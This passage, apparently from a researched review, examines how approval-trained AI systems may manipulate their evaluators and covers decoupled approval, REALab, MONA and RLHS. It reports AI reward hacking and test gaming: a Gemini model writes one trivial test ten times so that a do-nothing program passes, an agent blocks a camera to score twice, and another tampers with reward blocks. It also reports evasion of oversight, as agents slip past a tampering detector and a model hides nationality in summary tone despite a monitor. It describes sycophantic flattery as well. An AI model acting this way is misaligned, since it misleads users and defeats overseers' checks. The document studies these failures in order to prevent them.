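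The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery, discount it and use the information that remains. On this account people are misled only when a model flatters more than they expect, or when they don't know that it flatters. Less frequent users of AI moved less towards the other side, which fits this explanation.

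Part of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues probably comes from the subject matter. A chatbot can supply useful facts about an investment, but its only information about a quarrel comes from the user. The study designs also differed, since Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot and with a more flattering one.

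The ratings are easier to reconcile. Ordinary models already agree with people often. In Naveed and Fain's study, the version without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one standard test. People rated models lower for agreeing less than this, but not higher for agreeing more. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots in their study, 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, but the alternatives were neutral and challenging. Training on average approval may therefore push models up to roughly their present level of flattery and keep them there. But averages reveal little about a small group of users who reward much more extreme behaviour, which is the case Williams and colleagues simulated.

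### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Records of real use can show whether such users exist. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that the user had actually come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed.

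The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had occurred, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, but users who seemed to have acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer, and many of them expressed regret. In one group of cases, people had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately felt that it did not sound like them.

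In records of real use, the closest thing to induced approval comes from users who appear to have adopted false beliefs during a conversation and approved of it. But many of them had asked for confirmation of something they already suspected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply. They may have approved because Claude changed their minds, or because it told them what they had hoped to hear. The regretful users suggest that ratings can reveal harm when people notice it in time, but a person who still believes the conspiracy theory sees no reason to complain.

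High user ratings affect a model only if training rewards the kind of answers that receive them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from did not much change the share of potentially harmful answers it chose. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did not select against them either.

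### Change over months of training

Approval training produces induced approval in real people only if the system changes how people judge, the changed people approve more of the same behaviour, and training on their approval then reinforces whatever changed them. None of these studies observed all three together. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained their models, but on simulated users. The longest trials with real people lasted three and four weeks and used models that did not learn from the participants. The records of Claude's use cover a year of ratings, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and could not follow individuals across conversations.

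There is also little evidence on longer optimisation horizons, which might reward a system for changing people slowly. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this result to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment did not show that effect.

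A direct test would randomly assign people to a system that keeps learning from their ratings or to one that stays fixed, and have both groups judge the same set of answers every few weeks. Williams and colleagues considered repeated training on real users too costly for their settings and possibly unethical, since it could mean letting a model learn to encourage someone's addiction. A company that already retrains its assistant on user feedback could run a milder version with everyday requests instead of dangerous ones.

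PRISM-X covers the same individuals over the longest period and shows mostly stable preferences. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against a large change in what people say they want. It is weaker evidence about how they judge particular answers, because people can keep the same general views while applying lower standards. After three months of soothing, Alice might still agree that she wants an assistant to help her eat well, yet give a 9 to one that orders her a burger.

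## Separating the judgement from the action being judged

In ordinary approval training, the evaluator rates an action after the system has taken it. By then the action may have changed how she judges, and training uses her rating to reinforce that same action. To avoid this, researchers have proposed asking for her judgement before the system acts, asking her about an action other than the one the system took, or asking people who have never dealt with the system.

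### Asking before the system acts

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which choose each action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it after careful thought. A goal-directed system instead looks for actions that lead to a certain outcome. If that outcome is a high rating, the system can reach it by changing the overseer. Changing the overseer doesn't work for an approval-directed agent, because the overseer judges the plan before the agent carries it out. A plan to wear down Alice's resolve over three months might end with her giving 9s, but she would reject it if asked in January.

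Christiano defended the idea in a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. He considers a system that might take its user's brain apart to learn everything about what the user wants. The user would plainly disapprove, so an approval-directed agent wouldn't do it. He also argues that people can judge actions more easily than whole futures. Suppose a system must pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the system knows, not where it actually is.

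*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method in which the system sends a supervisor a description of the action it proposes, and the supervisor scores it before the system acts. Suppose Alice's assistant orders her a burger, and eating it puts her in such a good mood that she rates the order 8. If the assistant had asked her beforehand, she would have rated it 3, and training would have used the 3.

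This separation works less well for advice. The assistant can describe a burger without delivering one, but Alice has to read a reply to judge it, and a flattering reply flatters her as soon as she reads it. Christiano acknowledges the more general problem that training would favour proposals that distort a person's judgement merely by being seen, and he reports that some researchers consider this a fatal objection.

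Asking first is also slow. Uesato and colleagues call their version impractical because a person would have to score every action before the system could continue, so they looked for a method that gives similar protection but lets the supervisor answer later.

### Asking about a different action

The idea comes partly from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives its maximum reading. An ordinary learner learns how good the shower is only from readings it takes there, so it never gets evidence that those readings are wrong. In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, the robot can also learn about the shower while it is elsewhere, for example from stories.

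*Decoupled approval* applies this to human ratings. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the evaluator about the other, called the query. Training reinforces only the query. For example, Alice's assistant might send her an encouraging message and ask what she would think of a soothing one.

The mathematics uses the model from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), in which the system's own actions may have corrupted the feedback it receives. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the evaluator's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$. The proof assumes that corruption adds an amount $c(s')$, which depends on the state $s'$ that the system's action leads to but not on the query. Let $w$ be the policy's adjustable parameters and $\pi_w(k \mid s)$ the probability of choosing $k$ in state $s$. The algorithm runs as follows.

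1. Set $w$ to its starting value.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
3. Draw an action $a$ from the policy, and independently draw a query $k$ from the same policy.
4. Take action $a$, which leads to the next state $s'$.
5. Receive the rating of the query, $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c(s')$.
6. Replace $w$ with $w + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)$, and return to step 2.

In the last step, $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $k$ more probable. The rating $\tilde d$ and a small constant $\alpha$ set how far they move. If $k$ always equalled $a$, this would be the standard policy-gradient method with approval as the reward.

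The proof works out the average update, leaving out the constant $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c(s'))\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big]$$

The corruption splits off into a separate product because $s'$ depends on the action, and the system drew the action independently of the query. The last factor is zero:

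$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s) = \nabla_w \sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s) = \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

When corruption adds the same amount to every rating, it pushes up the probability of every action, but probabilities must sum to one, so these pushes cancel on average. The average update is therefore the same as with uncorrupted approval. A single update can still be far off, and a larger corruption takes more ratings to average out.

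### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant can either help or flatter. Helping merits a rating of 1 and flattering merits 0, but flattery puts the evaluator in a good mood, which adds 5 to whatever rating she gives next. The assistant flatters with probability $p$. The table shows the average rating for each action.

| How the evaluator rates | Helping | Flattering |
|---|---:|---:|
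| She rates the action the assistant took | 1 | 5 |
| She rates a separate query, and flattery raises every rating | $1 + 5p$ | $5p$ |
| She rates a separate query, and flattery raises only ratings of flattery | 1 | $5p$ |

In ordinary training, flattery beats helping 5 to 1. With decoupling, the good mood raises the ratings of both queries equally, so helping stays ahead by one point at any value of $p$.

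The last row breaks the assumption behind the proof. Here the assistant's flattery makes flattery itself seem better and leaves her opinion of helping unchanged. Queries about flattery average $5p$, which exceeds 1 once $p$ is above 0.2. If the assistant starts by flattering 10 per cent of the time, flattery averages 0.5 and training makes it rarer. If it starts at 30 per cent, flattery averages 1.5 and training makes it more common, which raises its average rating further. For a policy with one adjustable parameter that sets $p$ through the usual S-shaped curve, the average push towards flattery is proportional to

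$$p(1-p)(5p-1)$$

which changes sign at 0.2.

Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing". They concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling may still work if the system rarely chooses such actions. The example supports this, since decoupling suppresses flattery that starts out rare, whereas ordinary training reinforces flattery however rare or common it is at first. But language models often agree with users before this kind of training begins, so a developer can't assume that flattery will start out rare enough.

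A good mood fits the original assumption fairly well, because a cheerful person may rate everything more generously. Persuasion usually doesn't fit it. If the assistant convinces Alice that calories don't matter, she rates a burger higher and perhaps a salad lower.

Advice violates another of the model's assumptions, that only the action can change the state and asking a question has no effect. When a query is a piece of text, the evaluator has to read it, and it can flatter or persuade her even if the assistant never sends it as a reply. The query then affects its own rating, which decoupling was supposed to prevent.

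Even when corruption affects all queries equally, drawing the action to ask about independently of the action taken may not be enough. Uesato and colleagues also tested an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's approval and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their two-action example, one action merited a rating of 1, while the other merited 0 but added 10 to any rating. When the corrupting action had the higher estimate, the program usually took it and usually asked about it, so most ratings of that action were inflated. The better action was rated more often in periods when ratings were not inflated. The two draws were independent at each step but correlated over the whole of training, because both followed the same changing policy.

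The remedy was to give larger updates to queries the program was less likely to make. With this correction, the program favoured the better action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without it. Ordinary approval training never reached that level.

### The 2020 experiments

Simulations usually deliver rewards through a channel that the learner can't touch. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to remove that protection. A program sends each reward or rating by setting the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object. The program repositions one of the blocks each time it writes a number, so moving that block spoils only the next reading, while moving the other spoils every later one.

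In the task "Unlock Door", the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true number by more than 10. They scored every agent by the true value of the apples it collected. The table shows the results for ordinary reward training, with and without a detector, and for the policy-gradient versions of approval training.

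| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reward training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent moved the blocks and mostly ignored the apples. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions collected apples, but tampered when they came across the blocks on the way. One decoupled approval algorithm reduced the tampering rate to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably bumped into blocks by accident. The other, which used running estimates, reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

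Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement over standard training. Both kinds of approval training also counted only the current step's rating, which removed any benefit from arranging later chances to tamper. Their feedback was richer too, because it came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so its ratings reflected each action's long-term value. The cleanest test of decoupling is therefore the fall from 18 to 6 per cent, which came with a slightly higher return.

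The tampering detector was another neural network, which the researchers trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It reduced the agent's reward when it flagged possible tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50 per cent confident. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, this agent tampered without the detector ending the episode. The AI judge in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment later failed in much the same way. Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering without having to detect it.

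Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that if an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that stores its ratings, the overseer needs to notice only that this wouldn't help with the assistant's job. The overseer doesn't have to recognise it as tampering or penalise it. Shah also points out that the experiments restarted the world after each episode, which undid any damage. Outside a simulation, the damage might be permanent. Decoupling only avoids reinforcing a harmful action after the system has tried it, which may be too late if one attempt is enough to ruin the feedback.

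Each result in the experiments is an average over only two training runs, which the researchers tested for 5,000 episodes. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Human evaluators would also find decoupled questions harder, because they would have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent did not take.

### When the evaluator stays changed

The neural network that supplied approval in REALab never changed, and the agent could interfere only with the message that carried its judgement. Even when the agent moved a block permanently, every later reading was off by the same amount, so the network's ranking of the actions was unaffected. Decoupled approval worked because the uncorrupted judgement could still be recovered.

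If the system changes the evaluator permanently, a judgement it hasn't influenced may no longer exist. Suppose the person in the illustration permanently comes to prefer flattery. She now rates flattery 5 and helping 1, whatever the assistant has just done, so choosing the query independently gives the same average ratings as ordinary training. The threshold of 0.2 also disappears. Even if the assistant now flatters only 1 per cent of the time, she rates flattery 5 whenever she is asked about it, and training makes flattery more common.

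Kumar and colleagues define a user's true reward by their idealised preferences before any manipulation. On that definition, the extra five points for flattery are corruption that depends on the query, so the proof doesn't apply. A developer could instead treat the user's changed preferences as her true approval. The proof then applies, and decoupled approval correctly trains the assistant to flatter her. The ratings are identical under both definitions, so the algorithm can't use them to decide between the two.

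Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can't learn the true reward if the corruption can take any form. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every world with a true reward $R$, there is a mirror world where the true reward is $1 - R$ and corruption makes all the observations the same. A policy can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. As a result, every policy's worst-case shortfall, compared with the best policy for that world, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

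Learning therefore requires an assumption about where the feedback is sound. Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that it is sound in a set of safe states, such as the laboratory where engineers have made sure that a robot's reward sensor works. For an assistant, the equivalent could be Alice's judgements in January, before the assistant had influenced her, or the judgements of people it has never influenced.

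### Asking people who have not dealt with the system

A fresh rater is someone who judges the system's actions without having used it. Suppose a stranger reads Alice's April conversation and rates the soothing reply. Alice gives it a 9, but the stranger might give it a 4 because the assistant hasn't spent three months soothing them. If training uses only the stranger's rating, making Alice easier to please doesn't raise the assistant's score.

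The assistant may still change Alice as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

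In its strictest form, this separation would score an answer only if nobody had read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed such a design for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Usually the oracle gets no reward, and people read its answer after it has shut down. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. If $E$ is the event that the answer stays hidden, $F$ is the quantity the oracle must predict and $o$ is its answer, the reward is

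$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 when $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The scoring rule $S$ gives the highest average score for an honest estimate. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, its estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong, as the design intended.

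Someone can check profits without reading the forecast, but a person has to read a reply to judge whether they approve of it. Approval training can therefore at best separate the person who rates a reply from the person who has been using the assistant. That protects against changes that built up over earlier conversations, but the reply can still influence the rater who reads it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled in this way by the answers they were rating.

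Krueger and colleagues tested a related safeguard called context swapping. They trained many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of an environment, and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection could favour a learner that changed its environment to do better later, even if its training counted only immediate reward. To prevent this, they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner inherited the benefit of any change.

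Context swapping largely worked in two simple tests. In one, a learner could give up some reward now to earn more in the next round. Swapping usually reduced this behaviour to near the level seen without selection, except in groups of only ten learners with selection at every step, where it still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

Swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where seeing an article increased users' interest in similar ones. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far selection caused the simulated users to change. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this setting because the groups of users come to differ, so the best recommendations for one group may no longer suit another. Their argument for swapping also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. In the simulation, swapping kept each learner from meeting the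 users it had just changed, but it still met users whom other learners had changed.

Real raters may have the same problem. Someone who has never used one company's assistant may have spent a year with a competitor's, trained in much the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that if an oracle's answer is hidden and people respond by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. A rater is fresh only with respect to systems they have not used, so a developer who wants a rater fresh to a whole group of systems would need to find someone who has used none of them.

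Fresh raters also have existing tastes, including the liking for flattery that made the PRISM-X models more sycophantic. Replacing Alice with a stranger removes the approval that the assistant caused in Alice, but it doesn't make the stranger a good judge of advice.

Using raters the system has not influenced excludes good influence along with bad. After working with an AI tutor, a pupil might enjoy a lesson on a difficult sonnet that a newcomer would find dull. Training the tutor on the newcomer's ratings would discourage the lesson, although the pupil may be the better judge of it.

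Alice, too, knows things a stranger doesn't. The stranger can read what the assistant told her about dinner but can't see whether she ate better afterwards, how she felt, or whether constant reminders made her give up. A developer could send the stranger Alice's medical results and a diary, but Alice would be writing the diary after three months with the assistant, which may have influenced her account.

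## Changing the time span of reward and the moment of judgement

When Alice rated her assistant every evening, soothing scored lower than encouragement at first and higher later. Training that counts a week of ratings reinforces the early soothing because high ratings follow it, while training that counts only that evening's rating favours encouragement. Shortening the optimisation horizon can therefore remove the reward for changing an evaluator. Other researchers recommend nearly the opposite, delaying the judgement until the evaluator can see how the advice turned out.

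### Three effects of the horizon

Some researchers recommend systems with short horizons to prevent them from influencing people, but others have given examples in which a system with a horizon of one step still does. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

The time span of reward affects what a system can learn. If changing someone takes at least ten steps, a system can't learn to do it from training that counts only five steps of reward. Lengthening the span makes new kinds of influence possible without ruling out any of the shorter ones.

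The horizon also determines whether influencing the person increases total reward. Changing a person usually lowers reward at first, which is why showing Bob conspiracy theories became the best policy only when the horizon was at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with no randomness and only two cognitive states, in which one action moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. Suppose the system can get more reward per step in the long run from the changed person than from the unchanged one, and the person rates each step as they are at that step. Then, with a long enough horizon, every best policy changes the person, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain continues at every later step. For example, if influence loses 100 points at first and then adds half a point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 200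 steps.

The third effect is a reason for longer horizons, because a short one can miss the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the recommender whose clickbait disillusions its user. The following scores are invented.

| Reader's state | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trusting | 5 | 7 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 2 |

One piece of clickbait makes the reader disillusioned from the next step on. A recommender that counts only the current step always shows clickbait, scoring 7 at the first step and 2 at each later one. A recommender that counts the current step and the next can score 9 by showing clickbait twice, or 12 by showing news and then clickbait, so it shows news. It plans again at each step and makes the same choice, so it never shows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring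 longer horizons.

A short horizon can reinforce behaviour that induces approval, as well as behaviour that doesn't, such as clickbait. If a flattering reply pleases the user at once and also makes him a little less critical the next day, training with a one-step horizon reinforces the reply for its immediate rating, and the lasting change in the user is a side effect.

### MONA: a short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

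A system trained only on immediate reward has trouble learning anything that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

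where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the expected reward from all later steps, shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$. MONA replaces the second term with an approval score:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. For Alice's assistant, a dietitian could score tonight's reply by how much it is likely to help Alice eat well. Alice's ratings in April would then not affect how the assistant is trained on a reply from January.

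Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A system hacks its reward when it scores highly through behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Soothing Alice until she gives 9s is a multi-step hack because the early replies lower her standards and the later ones receive the high ratings.

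In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer because it could otherwise solve most of the problems, leaving little for training to improve.

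After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the gap. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program earned later.

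The second experiment concerned hidden reasoning. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A rewarded decision scored 1 and any other scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

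$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly this limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none in either model's summaries. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones.

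This result is weaker evidence about monitors than it appears, because the monitor's penalty may not explain why the model hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still encoded nationality in the tone of the summary without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

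The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn two points by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

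MONA also worked when training began with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent still learned the intended behaviour, so the method did more than keep it from discovering that it could block the camera.

### Where the approval comes from

In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added random errors, the agent often needed a longer horizon to succeed at all. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

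Basing approval on outcomes did more damage. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed model made each decision from a summary written by the model in training, and the reward for that decision served as approval of the summary. The horizon was still a single step, but the model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The fixed model responded to the tone, so the hack returned even though the model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions.

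Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The most cautious overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only actions that would help with that. They expect most cases to suit an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be to the system, without watching what the system does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who runs the whole task and scores the result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets fall in between and might forecast better than one overseer, but in the loan task a trader could notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score and so reward the hack without anyone intending to.

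Heath tested approval that a program had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was hacking, and the difference was the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result shows that a weak approval signal can make MONA ineffective, but it is little evidence of whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

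### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

A system trained with MONA learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a move to be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

The limit depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA performs at least as well as an expert if approval equals the reward the expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards. If approval equals the reward expected under an optimal policy from that state, MONA finds an optimal policy. In 2025 they judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose hacks people might not detect.

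None of the experiments included an evaluator whose preferences could change, and the argument only partly applies to that case. MONA removes the incentive to arrange higher approval at later steps, but not the incentive to manipulate approval of the current step, for example by making a rater believe that an action will do more good than it will. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. This is a serious gap, because Williams and colleagues' models learned to encourage harmful habits in conversations of one or two turns.

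Like decoupling, a short horizon does not correct for changes that have already happened. If Alice supplies the approval herself in April, even training with a horizon of one evening reinforces soothing. MONA avoids this only if the approval comes from someone whose standards have not changed, such as the dietitian.

A shorter horizon also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the first happens to take the better path. Similarly, a short-sighted system could happen to make the first move of a long hack if that move is also rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

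### When selection restores the long horizon

A developer can shorten the time span of reward in one part of training and unknowingly lengthen it in another. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not. Training on immediate reward usually hides the incentive to change the environment for later benefit. An outer loop, which compares whole learners and keeps the better ones, can reveal this incentive, so that learners act on it.

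They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its score in each round is as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point in the next round. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour in this test, because a learner that cooperates gives up reward now to create better conditions for itself later. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect.

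Learners trained this way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which selects among learners. In large groups with frequent selection, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained only on immediate reward.

One explanation for the cooperation is that selection works over a longer period than the training inside each learner. To test this, the researchers used a different outer loop that added up reward over a set number of rounds, and it produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even when selection followed every round, so there must be another cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it benefits from good conditions when learners are compared. Selection therefore favours it even though nothing in the process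 looks ahead.

The same correlation affected a method with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates each action's value and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. If the learner cooperates for long stretches and defects for long stretches, cooperation mostly scores 0 and defection mostly scores −0.5, so defection loses its apparent advantage. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers set particular starting conditions. Decoupled approval with running estimates had failed for a similar reason.

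Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, prevented this in all the Q-learning runs. In the news simulation, where swapping had failed, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy, and less among those below that level. A developer who tested only less accurate recommenders could therefore miss the problem.

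Companies also select among whole systems, as OpenAI does when it compares candidate models on user ratings before release. Suppose a company trains five versions of an assistant with a horizon of one reply and keeps the version with the highest ratings after three months. That choice favours any version that has made its users easier to please, even though training rewarded each reply only for its own rating. Rotating users among the versions every day, a form of context swapping, would spread this benefit across all five, so the comparison would no longer favour the version responsible.

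### RLHS: judging after the outcome

People who rate advice as soon as a conversation ends have to predict how the advice will turn out. A shopper who gives an assistant five stars is partly predicting that she will like the television it recommended, and the assistant supplied most of the information behind that prediction. Training on her rating therefore rewards the assistant for making her too optimistic. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators what is likely to happen before asking them to judge.

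Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit she can expect from what she goes on to do. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing the conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In the first, the facts come from the shopper's own beliefs $b$, which depend on what the assistant told her, while in the second they come from a *world model* $W$, a program that simulates outcomes. Her state of mind still affects which television she buys in both, but with hindsight, a false claim about the screen can't make the purchase look better than it was.

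The world model can be another language model, or even the assistant's own, as long as its estimates of the facts don't depend on the conversation. Its errors then add noise without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead the shopper. Liang and colleagues also show that judging after enough simulated steps approximates judging the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, looking 50 steps ahead estimates the difference between two policies to within about 0.05.

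They tested the method on shopping conversations. The assistant knew the features of three products. The simulated customer could not see those features and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer's true benefit was 0 if he bought nothing and −1 if he bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid, so overpaying reduced it. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

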